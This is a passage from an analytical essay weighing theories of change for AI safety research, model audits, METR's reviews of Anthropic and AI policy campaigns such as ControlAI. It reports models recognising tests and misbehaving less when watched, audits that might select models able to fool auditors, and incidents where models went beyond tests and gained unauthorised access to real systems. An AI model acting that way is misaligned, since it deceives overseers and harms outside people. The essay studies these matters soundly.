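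A small discussion group rated the argument about faster safety research highest and the one about trust between rivals lowest, though Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

Most entries name a benefit but leave out some of the steps. Written out, the case for checking a finished model needs at least five:

1. The tools reveal what the model is aiming at.
2. Researchers find the problem before release.
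3. The company believes them and holds the model back.
4. The company learns enough to fix the problem.
5. No competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

Nanda's entry stops at the third step, and some readers doubted the last two. They argued that checking a safe model changes nothing, and that holding back a dangerous one may only leave someone else to do the damage. Others replied that a company might make its rivals more careful by publicising a failed check. *Impact stories for model internals*, a 2023 workshop exercise, looked for starting points that "have the right shape to be a theory of impact".

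Nanda later wrote that it was better to consider many routes than to plan backward from one fragile theory. That is good advice if the routes fail for different reasons. If each of the 19 routes has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 32%. But most of them require tools that reliably show what a model is doing. Suppose such tools have a 10% chance of existing in time, and each route has a 20% chance of working if they do. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 10%.

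A twentieth route would add almost nothing to that 10%. Evidence that the tools work would raise it to 99%, so researchers should test that shared assumption before they look for more routes. A long list also makes it easy to ignore bad news, because someone whose tool fails at one job can point to 18 others. Listing many possible uses is still a reasonable way to start when the research is cheap and nobody yet knows which uses are realistic, as with the laser.

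### Testing ideas on today's models

By 2025 Nanda was leading a team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and had become less hopeful. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that he thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), his team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. For a focused project, the team now recommends starting with a theory of change, choosing a "North Star" (a stepping-stone towards the final goal), and finding a "proxy task" on a current model to measure progress towards it. Evaluators would call the North Star an interim outcome and the proxy task an indicator.

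The team had learned this from experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that each would mean something to a person. It measured how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but the team learned little about whether the tools were useful. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The tools were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. But the team, like the founders of the Maternal Health Initiative, changed its plans after finding a weak link in its theory of change, and it gave the tools lower priority.

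The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

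| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers can make the model less aware that it is in a test | Observed, though the fix was partial |
| The test then shows how the model would otherwise behave | Plausible, but the intervention may have side effects |
| The company makes a better decision about the model | Not shown by the test result, and Anthropic released the model |
| The method works on much more capable models | Nobody can test this yet |
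| The world avoids a catastrophe | Nobody could tell whether this work was the reason |

Subtracting an unrelated pattern of the same size would help check the second link. If misbehaviour rose just as much, the 8% would be weak evidence about awareness of tests.

Researchers can also end up optimizing for a proxy task instead of the goal it stands for. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only picks up cases where a model explicitly decides to lie. It would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that was deceptive in subtler ways.

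*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that when researchers pursue both understanding and a measurable result, they end up prioritizing the measurable result. Other critics argued that Newton and Darwin could not have written a theory of change for their discoveries in advance, which is close to Galef's Hayekian argument. The DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven research, but it aims to spend only two weeks exploring before looking for a proxy task. Two weeks would have been too short for work like Newton's, so the rule makes more sense for one team than for a whole field. The team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

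### Auditing as a second chance

Outside testers can influence a company's decisions more directly. Apollo Research, which checks AI models for deception and other dangers, set out its plan in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). Its central argument is that good tests let a company solve alignment by trial and error instead of having to succeed at the first attempt.

Suppose each new model has a 50% chance of being safe, and an audit passes every safe model and catches 80% of unsafe ones. A company that keeps training new models until one passes will end up with a safe one 83% of the time.

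But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the company doesn't understand its mistake, it may keep making the same one. If every model is unsafe, each still has a 20% chance of passing, so there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will pass. Repeated testing would then select a model that can fool the auditors. Apollo Research recognises this danger and also warns that audits could create false confidence or give companies an excuse to do less safety work themselves.

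The plan lists eight assumptions, including that regulations will require independent audits and action on worrying results. Apollo Research thought companies should not choose their own auditors, since they would tend to pick cheap and lenient ones, but Anthropic was still choosing its own in 2026.

Another assumption is that companies can develop models safely before an audit. An incident in 2026 suggests that the audit itself also needs to be safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

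### What METR's reviews changed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants to stop an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. It tries to explain the danger from current and near-future systems rather than campaign for a particular response, and hopes governments will use the information if they become more willing to act. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets a goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

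By November 2026 there was evidence on several links in this plan:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies give METR enough access | Improving, but voluntary |
| METR reaches its own conclusions | Good |
| The public learns what METR found | Mixed, because companies can redact evidence |
| Companies act differently | A few cases, mostly small |
| Governments act differently | Weak |
| The risk of catastrophe falls | No direct evidence |

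Access improved quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

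METR staff finished one review under the earlier, more restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because safeguards or alignment training were working well. Limited abilities offer less protection as models become more capable.

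METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other points. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI doing research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models in use that July had been low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

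Readers can't always check METR's reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other AI developers information that could speed up their work. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

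Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only as much authority as the company chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority is harder to fix. If a company can withdraw access, an evaluator has a reason to avoid conclusions that might provoke it. Anthropic expanded METR's access a few months after the critical review in May, which is some evidence against this worry. But neither METR nor Anthropic has yet faced a review concluding that a company should not release a valuable model.

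The clearest change at a company came before METR had read the relevant files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed that the search had missed some, and these revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

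This is good evidence for one small link, because the company itself described the sequence and, in doing so, disclosed an oversight of its own. It also fits Apollo Research's suggestion that the mere existence of auditors might make companies slightly more careful.

Other changes are harder to credit to outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after its own three incidents and the one the UK institute reported. The two disclosures came five days apart, so their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between February and August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That increase could be due to more capable models rather than to METR's work.

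METR (2026) says it received a second version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks after the first, and expected the public report to follow that version. But a company can improve a report without making its model safer. None of these cases shows a review delaying or stopping a release.

The evidence about governments is even weaker. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, but this changes its own procedures, not how Britain governs AI. In the United States, companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators. METR's work may have made that pledge easier to imagine, but showing this would require evidence from the negotiators.

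Outside audits could turn into box-ticking if they become routine. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, warns of this risk.

### A plan without dates

Training organisations are further from the final goal, because they help people who may later do this kind of research. The London Initiative for Safe AI supports AI safety researchers and hosts training programs. For a centre like this, the chain might run as follows:

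1. Promising people come to the centre and become better researchers.
2. They find jobs in AI safety or start new groups.
3. They produce useful work that others would not have done.
4. AI companies or governments use it.
5. Advanced AI becomes safer.

A centre can observe much of the first two steps from its own records, though it needs a comparison group to know how many people would have found similar jobs anyway. The third step is harder to judge, and the fourth depends on people the centre doesn't control.

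A reader of the London Initiative's theory of change objected that it lacked dates and didn't specify who would do what. The reader also thought that it had too many stages for such a fast-moving field and that its last stages relied on a single channel.

Because the dates are missing, readers could overlook that the work would finish too late. Suppose training takes six months, finding a job and settling in takes a year, producing a useful result takes two, and getting a company to adopt it takes one more. That adds up to four and a half years. If dangerous systems arrive in three, the result would come too late even if every step went as planned. The DeepMind team is more explicit about time. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that could be useful within two to five.

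Relying on a single channel is a separate weakness. If everything depends on companies adopting the research, training twice as many people may do little to improve the odds of success. A second route through government would help more, as long as it didn't fail for the same reasons.

The reader recommended a critical path plan, of the kind NASA used for the Apollo program. Such a plan lists how long each task takes and which tasks must come before others. The longest sequence of dependent tasks determines the earliest possible finish. This would supply the missing dates, but to create a second route, the centre would also have to ask who besides AI companies could use its researchers' work, and train some people for those jobs.

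## Judging AI policy advocacy, 2025 and 2026

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In just under two years, its staff of at most ten people held 406 meetings with congressional offices. They wrote a model law and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills. In June 2025, the center stopped most of its work for lack of funding. It said it would need about $150,000 a month to start again.

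None of the three bills passed. A former employee who wanted more money for advocacy admitted that nobody really knew how much the center had achieved. The employee thought the center had hired too quickly and lacked a clear direction, and that two founding members had left early partly for that reason. But the employee also thought that funders held advocacy to a higher standard than research. One person who was asked to donate worried that when every large funder has turned a group down, the funders may know something they won't say in public.

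The closure led to an argument about which link was missing between research on AI risk and safer AI.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, the center's director, argued for advocacy in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts. He estimated that US AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

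Green-Lowe got these numbers from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, sorting people by job title, so a "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He left out technical researchers, government employees, groups that recruit or train people, and researchers based in Britain. He also left out his own ten staff, who he expected would soon have to leave the field. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1 researchers per advocate. If researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as professionals, the original ratio would fall to a little under three. He kept his list private, so outsiders can't easily check the sorting, but he would have to have made many mistakes for the true ratio to be one to one.

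He then ranked kinds of work by their distance from a decision that changes how AI companies behave:

| Steps away | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Congress passes a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | An advocate asks a senator to support the bill |
| 2 | Drafting | A policy expert writes the bill's text |
| 3 | Commentary | A paper argues about which models the bill should cover |
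| 4 | Theory | A paper lists the risks and benefits of freely downloadable models |

Green-Lowe thought most governance research was three or four steps away. He argued that the usefulness of people who support others depends on how many people they support. A surveyor is well worth hiring for a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two would do better with a third builder. By the same reasoning, 200 researchers are too many for 56 advocates.

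He also wrote that a movement's effect is roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If each is proportional to the number of people working on it, the 258 people would achieve the most by splitting evenly, with about 129 in each group, and would achieve 48% more than they do now. That supports moving about 73 researchers into advocacy, but not Green-Lowe's stronger conclusion that advocates should outnumber researchers. He can reach that conclusion only by also assuming that one more paper now adds less than one more meeting.

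He had some evidence for it. He listed "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed years earlier and that nobody was promoting. He had also met congressional staff who didn't know the basics, including one who asked for something explaining what a data center was. This is good evidence that Washington had too few people explaining AI, but weaker evidence that more of them would change any votes. His argument also depends on research having an effect only through advocates, whereas Dafoe had argued that much of its value lies in producing people whom decision-makers later trust.

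### Could advocacy make things worse?

If the impact of advocacy is the quality of an idea multiplied by the power behind it, powerful advocacy for a bad idea does more harm than weak advocacy. This was the usual reason for caution. Failed research mostly wastes money, but a failed campaign can leave a bad law in place for decades or make an issue partisan.

One of Green-Lowe's readers thought the second had already happened. Advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, which put some of them into practice, and that alone was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe considered this opposition shallow. He thought the mistake was relying on an executive order, which, unlike a bill, can't have sponsors from both parties. He had also written that about four hours of training stops most people from sounding partisan. If the reader was right, that training wouldn't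 have helped here, since the opposition came from who adopted the proposals and had little to do with how anyone described them. Insisting on sponsors from both parties is a better safeguard, though it lets either party block a proposal.

In July 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* that we might not be quite ready to regulate AI comprehensively. That September, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he applied the point to campaigns, arguing that a movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can stay united as they move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expected an AI safety movement to get stuck on old demands or drift towards more popular complaints about jobs or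 big technology companies.

Green-Lowe answered that waiting won't help because the technology will only change faster. His model law included an office to keep its technical thresholds up to date. That is a good solution for a law, but changing a demand that thousands of supporters joined to make is much harder than updating a threshold.

The two disagreed less than this suggests. Leicht objected to popular movements but valued expert advocacy, and he praised Encode, a youth group that had paired its work on AI with legislation against child sexual abuse material. He feared that protests would discredit the experts. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can help moderates as long as people can tell the two apart, and Leicht doubted that people could do so when the same funders supported both.

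### Is political will the bottleneck?

In 2026 the head of a French think tank made a broader version of Green-Lowe's argument, after two years of meeting officials in Europe and at international institutions. The author argued that the main shortage was political will, that most of the people in charge had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that companies weren't taking well-known precautions. The author admitted to having a stake, since the think tank does this kind of advocacy.

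The evidence included ratings by SaferAI, which grades how well AI companies manage risk. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 59%. The 24-point gap supports the author, because it consists of precautions that at least one company already takes. The remaining 41 points support a reader who replied that current best practices may not be enough, because earning those points would require better practices than any company has now.

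The essay also cited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt responded that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and the author changed the second figure to 19%. That would still be a very large benefit, but the estimate rose by 12 percentage points without evidence from any new treaty.

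"Political will" is hard to test because it covers every step from a worried official to an enforced agreement, and people can blame any failed agreement on a lack of it. The essay measures it by the number of members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI. That number rose from a handful in early 2023 to about 40 by mid-2026. The author says it doubles every five and a half months, but going from five to 40 in about 40 months takes three doublings, or one every 13 months. Public discussion is also an early step. The author counted only about three members who had gone much further, and gave as an example two senators who introduced a bill to require safety tests before a model's release.

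### 125 signatures in 16 months

ControlAI, a British campaign to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has produced more detailed numbers. In December 2024 it began contacting members of the UK Parliament, none of whom it knew, to brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did this work. Two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill followed.

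These figures come from a 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who call the campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare this as an obvious potential conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft. Many of the numbers also come from ControlAI. As a reasonable precaution, lgonza and the co-author published their work in parts so that others could criticise it, and the report includes enough detail for them to do so.

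Of the politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support it, about 48.5% signed. This conversion rate is impressive, but people who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the message than people who ignore the email. If, for example, ControlAI had written to 1,000 politicians, 160 had agreed to meet and 78 had signed, the conversion rate would be 49%, but fewer than 8% of those contacted would have signed. A new campaign that planned around the 49% figure would run out of politicians willing to meet sooner than it expected.

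### What a signature shows

The statement makes three claims. The first is that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which a politician can accept without sharing their fear. The second, bolder claim is that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The third is that Britain can manage the risks "by delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation". Labour made that promise before it won the 2024 election, so a Labour signatory is asking the government to keep it.

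lgonza rates this as a high level of commitment. It probably did take some nerve in early 2025 to put one's name to a statement about superintelligence. But the statement doesn't mention a particular bill, a deadline or a definition of "most powerful", so a signatory could later oppose almost any specific law without contradicting it.

The essay on political will gives another reason to think that signing is easy. It cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which a ten-minute conversation, using a careful form of doorstep canvassing, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that a half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser should achieve almost nothing. Yet nearly half of the politicians ControlAI briefed signed. It seems likelier that many of them didn't have to change their minds very much than that a good briefing is many times more persuasive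 than a good canvasser.

A signature is therefore a fair indicator that a politician has heard the argument and doesn't mind being associated with it. If donors reward ControlAI for the total number of signatures, the indicator could become less reliable (Goodhart's law), because staff would have a reason to seek the easiest ones. Members of devolved legislatures count as much as MPs towards the total, although they have little say over national AI law.

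Some of the 125 might have spoken up anyway, because AI improved quickly during those 16 months and politicians elsewhere were also talking about it more. ControlAI could find out how many by randomly choosing half of the MPs it hasn't yet approached, inviting them this year and the rest next year, and comparing what the two groups say in Parliament before the second group is invited.

### Compared with what?

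The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and a Greenpeace campaign that collected pledges from voters. The four campaigns below all asked members of Parliament to sign something. The last column is calculated from the assessment's figures.

| Campaign | What it asked for | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
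|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

By this count, ControlAI's results look ordinary. The assessment puts it ahead of Zero Hour because the assessment also counts peers and members of devolved legislatures. With those included, ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year and Zero Hour 45. But Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament. Per staff member per year, ControlAI gained about 31 signatures and Zero Hour between 22 and 45.

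There are good replies to this. Climate change was a familiar issue when Zero Hour began, and Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, hardly any legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The Big Ask had at least 120 staff and asked MPs only to sign a motion, which commits them to very little. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press. But a campaign usually signs up its most willing supporters first, so comparing ControlAI's 16-month average with one that covers more than five years favors ControlAI.

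One of the comparisons also mistakenly overstates ControlAI's share of parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign persuaded 1,152 local councillors, about 6.8% of the total, to sign a pledge in two months. lgonza compares this with ControlAI's 125 signatories, given as 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, but 32 of the signatories don't sit in either House. The remaining 93 make up 6.6% of that total.

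All eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful, so they set a high standard for gathering signatures. But they can't show how often signatures lead to laws, because the list leaves out campaigns that collected names quickly and then achieved nothing. If 20 campaigns reached 100 signatures and four of them won a law, someone who studied only those four would see a success rate of 100% instead of 20%. Zero Hour, which the assessment considers the closest match to ControlAI, had nearly twice as many supporters by May 2026, and its bill still wasn't law.

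### The amendment and the ministers

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists 11 other supporters: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Even if all 12 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it.

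ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told Computer Weekly that the amendment would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) is narrower. Ministers could have used the emergency powers only if an AI system had already caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important computer systems, and only if a data centre had made that system available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A company could train a superintelligent model in secret without meeting either condition. If the amendment had passed, ministers would have had to discuss the development of such systems in a report every six months, but they couldn't have used these powers to stop it, which is the step ControlAI cares about most.

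MPs debated Sobel's amendment with a long list of other proposals on 16 June 2026 but didn't vote on it. They voted on three other amendments that day and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords the next day, as MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reports. Two peers have since asked there whether the bill's rules for digital services cover generative AI at all, which is a much more basic question than who can switch it off. Their amendment is listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

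The votes that did take place show how hard it is for backbenchers to defeat the government. The closest was 162 to 246. To reverse it, 43 MPs on the winning side would have had to switch, nearly as many as had signed ControlAI's statement across all parties. Such a campaign can succeed only if ministers agree with it or come to fear a rebellion. Rebellions sometimes work. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on EU membership. They lost, but 15 months later the prime minister promised one. The number of MPs who would vote against their own party is therefore a more useful measure than the number who have signed.

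Ministers, meanwhile, were hearing mostly from the industry. Official records for the 15 months to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its AI laboratory had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total. lgonza uses these figures to measure the opposition, and rightly adds that ministers are supposed to meet companies and that briefing MPs is a different activity. But the figures also give reason to doubt ControlAI's plan, because it has concentrated on MPs, who are the easiest to reach but rarely decide what the British government does.

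A campaign can still reach ministers through backbenchers, who often table amendments they expect to lose, because a minister has to respond. An evaluator could compare the government's answers on superintelligence before and after the campaign and check whether officials wrote anything new in between. A changed answer would be a small result, but better evidence of progress than another 50 signatures.

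### From signatures to lower risk

The assessment recommends more money for ControlAI, which it considers among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction from AI. The comparison can't support this recommendation, because it only shows how quickly ControlAI's campaign recruited politicians relative to campaigns about the climate, Europe and Gaza. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI has to choose between ControlAI and other work on AI, such as testing models or lobbying ministers, and the assessment doesn't estimate what any of these would achieve.

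The missing steps also matter far more than the speed of recruitment. If the campaign raises the chance of a strong British law by five percentage points, and that law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1%, the expected reduction is 0.05%. If the true figures are half a percentage point and 0.05%, the expected reduction is 0.00025%, or 200 times less. Recruiting politicians twice as fast would at best double the result. Nobody knows which pair of figures is closer to the truth, and both are easy to defend. Most of the leading developers are American, so a British law might hardly affect them, but other countries might follow its example.

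Green-Lowe's argument for regulation has the same gap. He calculated that a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people would be worth $1 trillion, if each life is worth $1 million. His model law would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, so the benefit appears to far outweigh the cost. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1% needs justification, because the whole dispute is about that number.

ControlAI's work abroad may eventually help show whether its method, and not just a talented team in London, explains its results. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. If different people get similar results in different parliaments, the method probably deserves some of the credit. The assessors also plan to look at other groups that use the method. That would show whether it reliably recruits politicians, but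 not whether recruiting them makes anyone safer.

### Who can claim credit for a result?

Another approach is to start with a government decision and work back to its causes. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a much larger budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

AI safety groups had opposed the moratorium, but Leicht gives the populist right most of the credit for its defeat. In his account, senators believed ordinary voters disliked the idea, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, channelled that opposition. He writes that the contribution of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, was tiny compared with Bannon's.

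Blackburn's behaviour fits this. Just before the vote she agreed to a weaker version of the moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, and then abandoned the deal. She said it would let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives, and didn't mention extinction. Politicians' public reasons aren't always their real ones, so this is only weak evidence, which process tracing calls a "straw in the wind". But a safety group that claims to have changed her mind would need evidence at least as good, such as a message her office sent before she withdrew.

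The size of the vote is also a misleading measure of campaigners' influence, because they can't have persuaded all 99 senators. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, senators had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Safety groups can reasonably claim to have been a small part of the coalition that persuaded the few senators who made defeat certain.

Safety groups were more directly involved in California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The moratorium might have stopped the state from enforcing it. Secure AI Project, a group that works on state laws, can claim to have contributed because it was one of the bill's official co-sponsors, which in California usually means helping to develop a bill and get it passed.

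Showing that SB 53 would have failed without Encode isn't enough. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The legislature passed that bill too, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The main difference the second time was the bill's content. After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from AI companies. Wiener then expanded SB 53 along those lines.

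In this case, research seems to have influenced a decision. Newsom had asked for the report, and he was likely to see the bill again, so it was unlike most of the papers Green-Lowe complained about. The report could make a difference only because advocates had already got one bill to his desk and had another ready. He might have signed a milder bill without it, and his office's records from that summer would be the place to check. To claim more than a contribution, Secure AI Project would need similar evidence, such as a draft showing that a provision it wrote, and that nobody else was asking for, ended up in the law.
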